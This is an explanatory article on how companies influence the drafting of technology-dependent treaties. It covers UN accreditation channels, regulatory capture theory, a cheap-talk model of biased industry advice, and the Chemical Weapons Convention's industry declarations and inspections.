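# Industry participation in drafting technology-dependent treaties

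## How firms enter treaty negotiations

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Only states and some international organizations can conclude one, so private companies cannot vote in the negotiations or sign the result. A technology-dependent treaty is one whose rules nobody can write or check without detailed knowledge of a technology that private firms largely hold. For example, a ban on chemical weapons affects ordinary chemical plants, because many commercial chemicals can also serve as raw material for warfare agents, and a rule on online copyright affects telephone companies' networks. Governments have negotiated, or tried to negotiate, technology-dependent treaties on chemical and biological weapons, deep-seabed mining, climate change, digital copyright, telecommunications and cybercrime. An international agreement on advanced artificial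 intelligence (AI) would be another.

The wording of a treaty changes when a state proposes a change and the other states accept it, so a firm that wants different wording needs at least one government to propose it. Through formal channels, a firm, or more often its trade association, can attend the talks as an observer. Observers can usually speak or submit papers, but they cannot vote. Through national channels, a firm works with a single government, which may adopt the firm's view as its own position and may even put the firm's employees on its delegation.

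### The steps of treaty-making

A negotiation begins with a mandate, a decision by states to hold talks on a given subject. The mandate largely determines which industries the treaty will affect, but firms can seldom influence it except through their governments, because the rules for admitting outsiders usually come later. The UN General Assembly created the committee for the cybercrime treaty in December 2019 but set its timetable and admission rules only in May 2021, in resolution 75/282, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (UN General Assembly, 2021). The resolution called for at least six sessions of ten days each, followed by a draft for the Assembly. In the separate talks on a treaty on crimes against humanity, a preparatory committee had to decide at its first session which groups without UN accreditation could take part (American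 Branch of the International Law Association [ABILA], 2025).

The chair of the committee often then writes a first draft with the secretariat, the permanent staff who serve the talks, using proposals from states. Delegations go through the draft article by article and put disputed words in square brackets until they agree on them. A firm has its best chance of changing the treaty's words at these two steps, because nothing is final yet and a delegation with few specialists may welcome a workable definition from someone who knows the technology. Voting rules also matter. In the cybercrime talks, states could vote on a point of substance only after the chair told the committee that it had exhausted every effort at consensus, and the vote then needed a two-thirds majority. Under a rule like that, a firm that has persuaded a handful of governments can at least slow down a clause it dislikes.

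The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a 1999 glossary, defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the form and content of a proposed treaty. A conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Authentication, usually by signature, then makes the text definitive, and no state can change it alone. After that, a firm can get the wording changed only if the parties amend the treaty.

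Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to it. Signature obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and allows it to proceed to ratification, by which it consents to be bound. Adoption, signature and entry into force can be far apart. The General Assembly adopted a convention on cargo documents in December 2025 that was due to open for signature only in the second half of 2026, according to the UN Treaty Collection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications, opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

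Ratification gives each state time to seek domestic approval and pass the necessary laws. During that time, a firm that lost an argument in the talks can ask legislators to reject the treaty or ask its government to make a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. Some treaties forbid reservations, and no reservation may contradict the treaty's object and purpose.

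National law can settle many questions that affect companies. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, studied this stage in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), seven months after the treaty opened for signature. It found that officials were still working out companies' precise reporting duties. Congress had yet to write into law how the government would protect the trade secrets it received, and how foreign inspectors could enter private plants without breaching the US Constitution. The chemical industry also wanted a simple way to claim for losses caused by inspectors.

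Once a treaty is in force, its members meet as a conference of states parties, which can add technical rules. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*, the cybercrime convention's conference will review how states carry out the treaty and develop it through amendments or protocols. A protocol is a further treaty attached to the first. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, for instance, added specific obligations to a general 1985 convention on the ozone layer. When states draft a protocol, firms regain most of the chances to take part in negotiations that they lost when the original treaty was adopted.

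### Declarations, inspections and confidential business information

Arms control treaties that cover private industry impose particular burdens on firms, and the changes firms seek in the text often concern those burdens.

A declaration is a report that a treaty requires a state to make about relevant facilities, materials or activities on its territory. The state is responsible for the declaration, but companies have the information. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies that make, process or consume certain chemicals report to a national office, which passes the data to an international agency in The Hague. A state must submit its initial declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, and its annual production reports within 90 days of the end of each year. The Office of Technology Assessment found that these data differed in kind and quantity from what companies already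 collected for managers and regulators, and that the extra work would fall hardest on small firms. How a definition or threshold is drafted can determine whether a company has to report at all.

Inspectors then check the declarations. In a routine inspection, they visit a declared facility on a schedule or by random selection, without any accusation against the owner. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice when one state suspects another of a violation and requests it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought routine inspections would largely remove the need for challenge inspections at declared chemical plants, since a government would not want to waste a challenge on a site that inspectors could already visit.

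Both reports and visits can expose confidential business information, meaning commercially valuable facts that a firm keeps from competitors, such as process conditions or customer lists. A plant's records might show the temperature at which a reaction gives its best yield, which a rival could otherwise learn only by long experiment. The inspectors come from many countries, including some whose companies compete with the inspected firm. How much the firm could lose depends on how often inspectors visit, what they already know, whether they intend to spy, and whether anyone would pay for the information.

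Firms can limit the damage through managed access, procedures that let inspectors check compliance while the host shields unrelated secrets, for example by covering a piece of equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that good preparation could keep the threat to industrial secrets under control, and that inspections might add only slightly to it, since there are many other ways to steal them. Its outside reviewers included staff of DuPont, Dow Chemical and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, so the industry had a chance to contest that judgment, but the agency alone was responsible for it.

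### Formal channels

The standard way into UN talks is consultative status with the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). ECOSOC resolution 1996/31, *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations*, sets the rules. An applicant needs a democratically adopted constitution, authority to speak for its members, and members who control its policy by voting or a similar process. Most of its money should come from those members. A trade association fits these requirements far better than a single company does.

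Organizations with this status are generally admitted to UN treaty conferences. Others can apply by submitting details of their finances, governing body and membership, and states have 14 days to comment on each application. The resolution welcomes active participation but adds that it "does not entail a negotiating role." Accredited groups may speak briefly if the chair and the body concerned agree, and may submit papers, which do not normally become official documents. UN commissions can also ask an organization with special competence to prepare a study, without the usual word limit, which suits industry bodies with technical knowledge. Organizations with the status must disclose their voluntary contributions and donors to an ECOSOC committee and report on their activities every four years. The resolution does not require them to publish what their representatives tell delegates in private.

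States can also open a single negotiation to more participants. For the cybercrime treaty, the UN General Assembly asked the chair to draw up a list of other participants, expressly including the private sector. States could object to names on the list, and the committee made the final decision. The chair was also encouraged to consult interested groups between sessions. Approved organizations could submit papers of up to 2,000 words, which the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the negotiation's secretariat, posted online. It also posted successive drafts of the treaty, so outsiders could comment on the current text. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 155 technology companies, did not have ECOSOC status. Its *Submission to the Sixth Session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2023) went through the draft article by article and listed words to add, replace or delete.

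This access lasts only as long as states want it to. The UN secretariat proposed similar rules for talks on a tax convention in *Modalities for multi-stakeholder engagement in the work of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024). Observers would speak after states, if time allowed, and the rules would set no precedent for other committees. Access to the talks also doesn't guarantee access afterwards. Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, reports that in early 2026 states could not agree on whether, and to what extent, companies and other outsiders could attend the cybercrime treaty's follow-up bodies.

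The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, lets companies join in their own name. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025). A company can become a Sector Member in one or more of the agency's three sectors, which cover radio, technical standards and development. ITU's *Participation* lists Sector Members' rights at each type of meeting. In the study groups that prepare technical standards, they can submit papers, join debates and serve as chair. They have the same rights in their sector's advisory group and at its assemblies. At treaty-making conferences, they can observe and read protected documents but cannot submit papers or speak. Firms therefore have the most influence over technical work that governments may later draw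 on, and very little over treaty wording.

Industry associations can apply for observer status at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, copyright and related rights. They must supply their statutes, a list of officers and information about their members, and WIPO consults member states before it admits a national organization. A WIPO committee can also admit a group to that committee's sessions only. The rules of procedure that WIPO (1970) adopted and has since amended allow observers to join a debate when the chair invites them, but not to submit proposals or amendments or to vote. Committee meetings are closed unless the committee decides otherwise, so observer status can give an association access that the public lacks. Diplomatic conferences, where states conclude WIPO treaties, each have their own rules.

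Article 7 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change governs who may observe the climate talks. A body qualified in the treaty's subject may attend unless at least a third of the parties present object. The climate secretariat admits non-profit organizations, so a company's employees usually attend on a business association's badges. Most observers belong to informal groups called constituencies. The International Chamber of Commerce coordinates the business and industry constituency, passes on information from the secretariat and helps to arrange speakers. The speakers' list for the 2018 conference placed non-governmental organizations after all national statements (UNFCCC, 2018). Some governments have been concerned about conflicts of interest. Third World Network, an advocacy group, recorded that Ecuador asked the secretariat what rules it had for managing such conflicts among private-sector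 participants. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, by contrast, commits its parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests.

### National channels

Firms often have more influence through a national delegation than as observers, because observers speak late, if at all, and cannot table proposals. Governments choose their own delegates. Under the WIPO rules, a delegation may include advisers and experts, and any of them may act as a delegate if the head of the delegation orders it, so a company lawyer who attends as an adviser can end up speaking for a country. Delegates can also enter meetings closed to observers. Depending on the body and the state, the published list of participants may give a person's employer or only the government that sent them.

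Some governments consult industry through statutory committees. In the United States, the Trade Act of 1974 provides for advisory committees organized by industrial sector. Their members, many of them company or trade association staff, obtain security clearances and can then read confidential US negotiating proposals and comment before officials present them abroad. The government publishes the members' names, and the committees report to Congress on the finished agreement, but much of their advice during negotiations stays private. The system covers trade agreements, which can include rules on copyright or digital services, but it does not extend to arms control.

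Firms can brief governments privately without a statute providing for it. On 29 March 2022, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC) brought industry representatives and other experts together to inform the UK government's submissions and negotiating positions on the cybercrime treaty. GI-TOC's *UN Cybercrime Negotiations* (2022) is a public account of that meeting, though such conversations often leave no public record. An official who receives a firm's suggested wording in a meeting like this can propose it as the country's own, and other delegations may never learn where it came from.

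Firms lobby over ratification last, after the treaty's text is fixed. This lobbying can still be effective where a minority can block approval. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 votes are always enough to stop a treaty. US lobbyists must register and report their clients, the issues they worked on and the money involved, but not the wording they proposed.

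The rights that come with each channel differ as follows.

| Channel | Who may attend | Speaking | Text and drafts | What becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOSOC status | Trade associations and other membership bodies | Briefly, if the chair and body agree | Papers, no proposals; sees published drafts | Donors and finances, to a UN committee |
| Special accreditation | Firms and associations on a list that states approve | Usually after states, if time allows | Short papers; sees published drafts | Names and papers, online |
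| ITU Sector Membership | Member companies in their own name | Sector meetings yes, treaty conferences no | Papers to sector meetings, not to treaty conferences; sees protected documents | Names of members |
| WIPO observer status | Associations concerned with intellectual property | If the chair invites them | No proposals; sees meeting documents | Officers and membership, to WIPO |
| Climate business constituency | Business associations and the staff they bring | After states | Papers, no proposals; sees published drafts | Names of organizations and participants |
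| State delegation | Anyone the government appoints | Yes, for the state | Can draft proposals; sees what the delegation sees | Name, sometimes employer |
| US trade advisory committees | Cleared advisers | To US officials | Comments on confidential US proposals | Members and final report |
| Private briefing | Anyone officials invite | To one government | Can suggest wording; sees what officials share | Often nothing |
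| Ratification lobbying | Any firm | To legislators and officials | Too late for the treaty; can suggest reservations and national law | In the US, client, issue and spending |

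## Why negotiators need firms' knowledge, and when that becomes capture

Governments let companies into treaty talks partly to learn what the companies know. An official who drafts an inspection clause for chemical plants has to decide which chemicals companies must report, in what quantities, and what inspectors may look at. Plant managers, unlike most diplomats, know how much a piece of equipment reveals to a trained visitor. If the clause allows too much access, companies may lose trade secrets for no benefit, but if it allows too little, inspectors may miss a weapons program.

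Economists call it an information asymmetry when one side of a negotiation knows relevant facts that the other cannot easily check. A delegation can ask a company for those facts, but the company will be subject to the rule and so has a reason to slant its answer.

### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He thought industries wanted four things from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and enforced prices. They often prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy would soon attract new companies that would share it. His main test used US states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railroads on short journeys, and states where the railroads'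 average haul was longer tended to allow heavier trucks. Limits were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Stigler accepted that some rules burden the industry they cover, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them exceptional.

Readers now identify Stigler's article with the idea of "regulatory capture", but it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In a supplementary note published in 1975, Stigler recommended the doubtful method of inferring a rule's true purpose from its actual effects, including who gained. Carpenter and Moss object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that a search for winners will almost always succeed, because any regulation moves money around. They also warn against relying on colorful documents. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer,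 advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that enforced it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted it.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as the consistent or repeated redirection of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

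1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone else to prove wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a company's motive nor its benefit is enough to show capture, since companies can profit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a good rule suits them.

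These tests need some adjustment for treaties. A regulatory agency makes decisions for decades, while negotiators usually settle a clause once, so "repeated" means little. The treaty's declared purpose can serve as the account of the public interest, and successive drafts can show the shift. The third test is the hardest to apply, because governments have their own reasons to protect a national industry, such as jobs and tax revenue. If a government would have demanded the same change without hearing from its companies, the companies did not capture the clause, however much they gained from it.

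Most lobbying does not meet these tests for capture. A company that argues for a longer deadline and loses does not meet them, and sometimes a company wins its point and the public loses nothing. Suppose a chemical firm asks to cover a gauge that shows its reaction temperature, and inspectors can still establish from samples that the plant makes no nerve agent. The firm's interest is then compatible with the treaty's purpose. If the firm also won the right to refuse samples, inspectors could no longer check for nerve agent, and there would be a case for calling the result capture.

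Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap or replace the rule. They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation less strict or less costly than the public interest requires. Corrosive capture is the main danger in arms control and climate treaties, where a weak clause saves companies money. Copyright treaties can also produce the kind of capture Stigler described, because they create rights that some companies can enforce against others.

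Firms can also influence a rule without saying anything false. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for control over US rulemaking gained through an excess of information. Companies file so much technical material that officials struggle to process it and groups with less money drop out. A small delegation at a treaty conference would be at least as vulnerable. Under the same tests, a large volume of material is evidence of capture only if the industry used it deliberately and the rule then moved away from its purpose.

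A firm can also influence a treaty without changing anyone's mind. In "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying information, political intelligence and labor. This help lets the legislators do more to advance views they already hold. In treaty talks, a firm could give a friendly delegation a technical paper and a finished draft clause. The clause might then enter the treaty because that delegation had the means to propose it, even though no government had changed its position. The same help could strengthen a treaty if it went to a delegation that wanted good verification but lacked the staff to design it.

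### How much a biased adviser can tell

Sometimes negotiators depend on what a company tells them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from an adviser who knows more and wants a slightly different outcome. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the messages cost nothing to send and the listener cannot verify them.

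In a simple model, the protection that company secrets need during inspections is a number from 0 to 1. At 0, inspectors could see everything without harm, and at 1 the plant would need the fullest shielding. The company knows the number, but the negotiator knows only that every value is equally likely and must write a clause that sets protection on the same scale. The negotiator wants the clause to match the true need, while the company always wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the clause and the level it prefers, so a gap of 0.2 causes four times the loss of a gap of 0.1.

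The company cannot credibly report the exact number. If the true need were 0.4 and the negotiator believed whatever the company reported, the company would report 0.5. A negotiator who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the company would then report 0.6. Whatever discount the negotiator applies, the company gains by exaggerating a little more.

A vaguer report can be believable. Suppose the company can say only that its need is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The negotiator's best clause is the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A company whose true need is 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". A company whose true need is 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "above". Neither wants to lie, because lying would move the clause by 0.5, which is too far.

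The border has to be at 0.3. A company whose true need lies exactly on the border must be indifferent between the two messages, or companies just beside it would lie. If the border is x, the two possible clauses are x/2 and (1 + x)/2, and their midpoint is 1/4 + x/2. The company on the border wants x + 0.1, so it is indifferent only if x + 0.1 equals that midpoint, which gives x = 0.3.

The company cannot credibly use three messages. In *Lecture 4*, slides for a graduate course at MIT, Alexander Wolitzky (2024) derives that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. That difference is 0.4 here, so even if the lowest range had almost no width, the next two would need widths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale.

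Without advice, the negotiator would write 0.5, and the expected squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. Knowing that the need lies within a range of width w leaves an expected squared error of w²/12. The lower range is 0.3 wide and leaves 0.0075, and the upper range is 0.7 wide and leaves 0.041. The true need falls in the lower range 30 percent of the time, so the average error is 0.031. The company's two crude messages remove almost two-thirds of the error.

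The same calculation for other levels of bias gives these results.

| How much extra the company wants | Most detailed believable report | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number | 0 |
| 0.05 | Three ranges, with borders at 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | Two ranges, with a border at 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | Two ranges, with a border at 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.083 |

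At a bias of 0.25, the upper range would have to be wider than the lower one by 1, the length of the whole scale. That leaves nothing for the lower range, so the advice becomes worthless.

The company's bias does not win it extra protection on average. The clause is 0.15 in 30 percent of cases and 0.65 in the rest, which averages 0.5, the same as the average true need. A negotiator who knows about the bias allows for it, so the harm comes from lost information. The company shares in that harm, since it too would prefer a clause that tracked the true need more closely.

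A negotiator advised by a mildly biased company could do better by letting the company write the clause. The company would set protection 0.1 too high almost every time, for an expected squared error of about 0.009, less than a third of the error with believable advice. This is a real argument for letting industry draft clauses. The danger is that every clause would lean towards the company, and the benefit depends on the bias being small. With a bias of 0.5, the expected squared error would be about 0.17, twice as large as with no advice.

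The model makes strong assumptions. There is one company, one negotiator, one issue and a single message. The company knows the truth exactly, the negotiator knows how large the company's bias is, and the negotiator cannot commit in advance to how they will use the advice. Even then, 0.031 is the best that advice can achieve. There is always another stable outcome in which the negotiator ignores the company and the company, knowing this, says nothing useful. In real treaty talks, the size of the bias is often what negotiators know least about, so the exact figures matter less than the general finding that a firm's unsupported claims become less useful as its interests move further from the treaty's purpose.

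### What improves on bare advice

One easy improvement is to ask companies for a ranking. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, a buyer wants at most one, and the seller earns the same from either. The seller can credibly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a company that always wants more secrecy may still answer honestly when officials ask which of two documents would hurt it more to reveal. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, because even a slight private preference for one option could determine the answer.

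Negotiators can also consult an adviser with opposing interests. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who hears two biased experts in turn. It finds that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. In the opposed case, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. By this reasoning, ten chemical companies that all want more secrecy are little more useful than one, and an arms control group, or an industry that the exemption would harm, would add more. But the opposed adviser must also know the facts, and in a technology-dependent treaty the people who know them often work for the same few firms.

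Advisers with the same bias could still check one another if they answered separately. In a simple case set out by Wolitzky, the negotiator follows the two advisers' reports when they match and otherwise takes a decision that both advisers dislike. Each adviser then has a reason to tell the truth as long as the other does. This method works only if some decision is bad enough for both advisers and the negotiator would really take it. Firms could also defeat the method by agreeing on their answers beforehand, which is easy within a trade association.

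The surest remedy is evidence that does not depend on the company's word. In the model, a test that shows the negotiator only whether the true need is above or below 0.5 leaves an expected squared error of 0.021, already lower than the error from relying on the company's advice. The company can then credibly say which part of that half the need falls in, which reduces the error to 0.015. Trial inspections, which rehearse a proposed inspection at a real plant, can play this role in arms control talks. Negotiators should be wary if the company picks the plant, because it can choose one that makes inspection look harmful. The negotiator may not need to see the test results. Ivanov (2015), in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, designed a sequence of tests that keeps an adviser truthful even though only the adviser sees the results, as long as the listener chooses each test.

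Documents that a company cannot fake also help. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, a firm with strong proof that it needs protection will show it, so the negotiator assumes that a silent firm needs less protection. Firms with fairly strong proof then show theirs too, and so on for firms with weaker proof. The negotiator can't make this inference if firms can plausibly claim that they have no such records.

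Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that a decision maker's own private information can make an expert's advice less informative. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* likewise identifies settings in which extra advisers or better outside information leave the decision maker worse off. A delegation that hires its own experts may therefore get less informative advice from industry, although it will usually still want those experts.

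### What to establish about each negotiation

Judging an industry's part in a treaty starts with finding out what its firms knew that the delegations did not. If officials already had the facts, the firms' influence came from something else, such as money or labor. The firms' stake in the wording indicates how far to discount their advice. It also matters who could check their claims, such as a rival industry, a government laboratory, or officials who had watched a test. The last step is finding which words of the text changed and whether the change served the treaty's purpose or weakened it. A company's own boast of influence, such as Olney's letter, is poor evidence that it changed the text. A change between two drafts that matches a company's paper is much stronger evidence, although a government may have had the same idea independently.

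## The Chemical Weapons Convention: manufacturers help design declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they own. Governments negotiated it in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum with about 40 members. Earlier arms control treaties had mostly limited weapons that governments owned, so private companies could ignore them. This one also covers commercial plants, because some of the chemicals they handle can be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink and is one reaction step away from mustard gas. Few delegations knew which of these chemicals were traded in bulk or how plants recorded their output, so they needed the manufacturers' help.

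### From opposition to support

During the First World War, part of the US chemical industry made poison gas. It then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. During the Vietnam War, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image, and the large companies began to avoid any link with chemical warfare.

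The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 or so member companies owned more than 90 percent of US chemical production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons. US companies no longer made the weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. The association thought it would do better to help shape the treaty than to face a finished text it disliked. It also expected good publicity from supporting a ban and very bad publicity from opposing one.

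For some years, foreign inspections of US plants remained unlikely because the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990) traces how that changed. In 1984, the United States proposed that states should have no right to refuse an inspection, and the Soviet Union objected that such measures would interfere with peaceful economic activity. In August 1987, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted short-notice inspections without a right of refusal. Two months later, the CMA's board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty. The two events may not have been connected, but the Soviet shift gave the association a much stronger reason to care about the wording of the inspection clauses.

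### How the companies reached the negotiators

The CMA set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten large companies, which met US officials regularly to discuss unresolved points in the talks. Its chairman, Will Carpenter, a vice president in Monsanto's agricultural group, also testified for the association at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). Through these meetings, the companies could influence the position of the powerful US delegation before it spoke in Geneva.

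In September 1989, the Australian government hosted the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons in Canberra. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and the companies represented accounted for about 95 percent of world chemical production. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe jointly pledged to work with governments for a global ban.

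Six of these associations then formed an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva to give the negotiators practical advice. Their members included competitors from several countries, but all wanted inspections that protected trade secrets. Carpenter later claimed that the industry had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty needed.

The negotiating committee also met company representatives several times from 25 to 27 June 1991, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991). They discussed how inspectors should check the industry, which chemicals belonged on the treaty's lists, how to collect data from companies and how to analyze samples. They also discussed mixtures with only a little of a listed chemical, and chemicals that a plant made and used up on the same site.

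### What companies must declare and when inspectors can visit

The treaty bans all toxic chemicals, including unlisted ones and ones not yet invented, unless someone makes them for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity. The treaty's lists, called schedules, determine how much companies must report and how often inspectors may visit them.

Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas, along with chemicals that can be turned into them in one step. They have almost no commercial use, and a country may keep no more than one tonne of them in total for research, medicine and protection against attack. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in very large amounts, including phosphorus trichloride and phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War.

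Another category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make discrete organic chemicals, meaning most carbon compounds not listed on the convention's schedules. Reporting rules are stricter for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because many warfare agents contain these elements. Plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt, which excludes oil refineries.

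| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount that requires a declaration | 100 grams | 1 kg of the hallucinogen BZ, 100 kg of other potential agents, 1 tonne of precursors | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
| Yearly amount that allows routine inspection | 100 grams | Ten times the amount for a declaration | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
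| Notice of inspection | 24 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest visit | Set in an agreement with the facility | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Most visits a year | Depends on the facility | Two per site | Two per site, within a national limit | Two per site, within a national limit |

A plant that makes 35 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride in a year, and no other relevant chemical, exceeds the 30-tonne reporting threshold. The company must report the plant to the national office, which includes it in the country's annual declaration. Inspectors cannot choose the plant for a routine visit because its output is below 200 tonnes. If output grew to 250 tonnes, they could select it at random, give five days' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. At either level of output, another government that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection.

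The national limit applies to a country's Schedule 3 and other sites together. Inspectors can make three visits a year plus 5 percent of the number of declared sites, up to 20 visits. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive eight visits a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites, so a country with 2,000 sites can receive no more visits than one with 340, and each of its sites is much less likely to be inspected.

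The treaty uses the "plant site" as the unit for declarations and the "plant" as the unit for inspections. The committee's chairman, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, explained the benefit of each in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Declaring whole sites spared companies from listing every building, while inspecting single plants kept inspectors near the relevant equipment and addressed companies' worries about interference. He added that this apparently technical distinction had caused some of the most stubborn disputes in the talks.

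### Managed access and confidentiality

Bernauer found that several non-aligned states, including India and Brazil, feared that rivals would use intrusive inspections to embarrass them or spy on them. The Western countries, with their large private industries, worried more about commercial secrets. A British proposal in the 1980s would have let an inspected state offer alternatives to full access, such as observation from outside a building or samples taken around it.

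The rules for challenge inspections developed from that idea into managed access. Under the June 1992 draft, a state sends its request to the head of the inspectorate and to the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. The requesting state can keep the site's location secret until 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive in the country.

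The host may then shield installations and information unrelated to the treaty. In exceptional cases, it must still admit at least individual inspectors to certain sensitive areas, and it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

Routine inspections have their own protections. Inspectors have automatic access to the declared plants at Schedule 2 and 3 sites, but need the host's agreement to see other plants there. At "other" facilities, managed access applies even inside the declared plant. Facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals need a written agreement on how inspections will proceed. Schedule 2 sites need one too, unless the state and the inspectorate both waive it.

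An annex on confidentiality also binds the inspectorate, which may ask only for the information it needs, must classify and protect what it receives, and must investigate suspected leaks. A state can reject individual inspectors in advance.

### Trial inspections

Governments tested many of these ideas at real facilities before they settled the text. The Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons listed 13 papers on trial inspections in its 1991 report to the Conference on Disarmament, and its 1992 *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* lists three more. Thirteen countries took part, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Iran, Switzerland and New Zealand. The 16 papers describe at least 18 inspections, because some cover more than one. The United States had also held earlier inspections, since it was already reporting on its third and fourth.

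Britain held practice challenge inspections at civil chemical plants, Germany held a trial inspection at a large chemical complex, and Australia held one at a plant in the Schedule 3 or "other" category. The US chemical industry ran its own tests of the reporting and inspection procedures.

British officials, who also rehearsed challenge inspections at government sites, concluded that managed access could protect sensitive information while letting inspectors do their work. A US rehearsal at a factory for rocket or gun propellant suggested a limit to that protection. Analysts examined samples that inspectors had collected outside the building, and Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later cited the exercise to show that chemical analysis can reveal secrets that covering the equipment does not protect.

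Canada held joint trials with the Netherlands, Germany with Britain, and Poland with the Soviet Union. These are better evidence than trials in which a government picked its own site and reported its own result, because officials from a second country took part. Similar trials could also help the drafters of an AI agreement.

### The June 1991 proposal

The talks had concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. Most of these plants were in Western countries. In June 1991, the CMA and its foreign counterparts urged the negotiators to cover every plant in the world that could make warfare agents or their precursors, and to choose plants for inspection at random. In return, the companies wanted procedures that protected their legitimate business interests.

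The proposal for random checks had a sound security argument. A government that wanted to cheat would be foolish to use a plant that inspectors already watched, but it could use an ordinary pesticide or pharmaceutical plant. Random checks would make that riskier.

Covering more plants also suited the companies that proposed it. Western firms would face inspections anyway, and wider coverage would place similar burdens on competitors elsewhere. It would also reduce each plant's chance of being inspected. Because wider coverage served the treaty's purpose as well as the companies' interest, this was not a case of regulatory capture.

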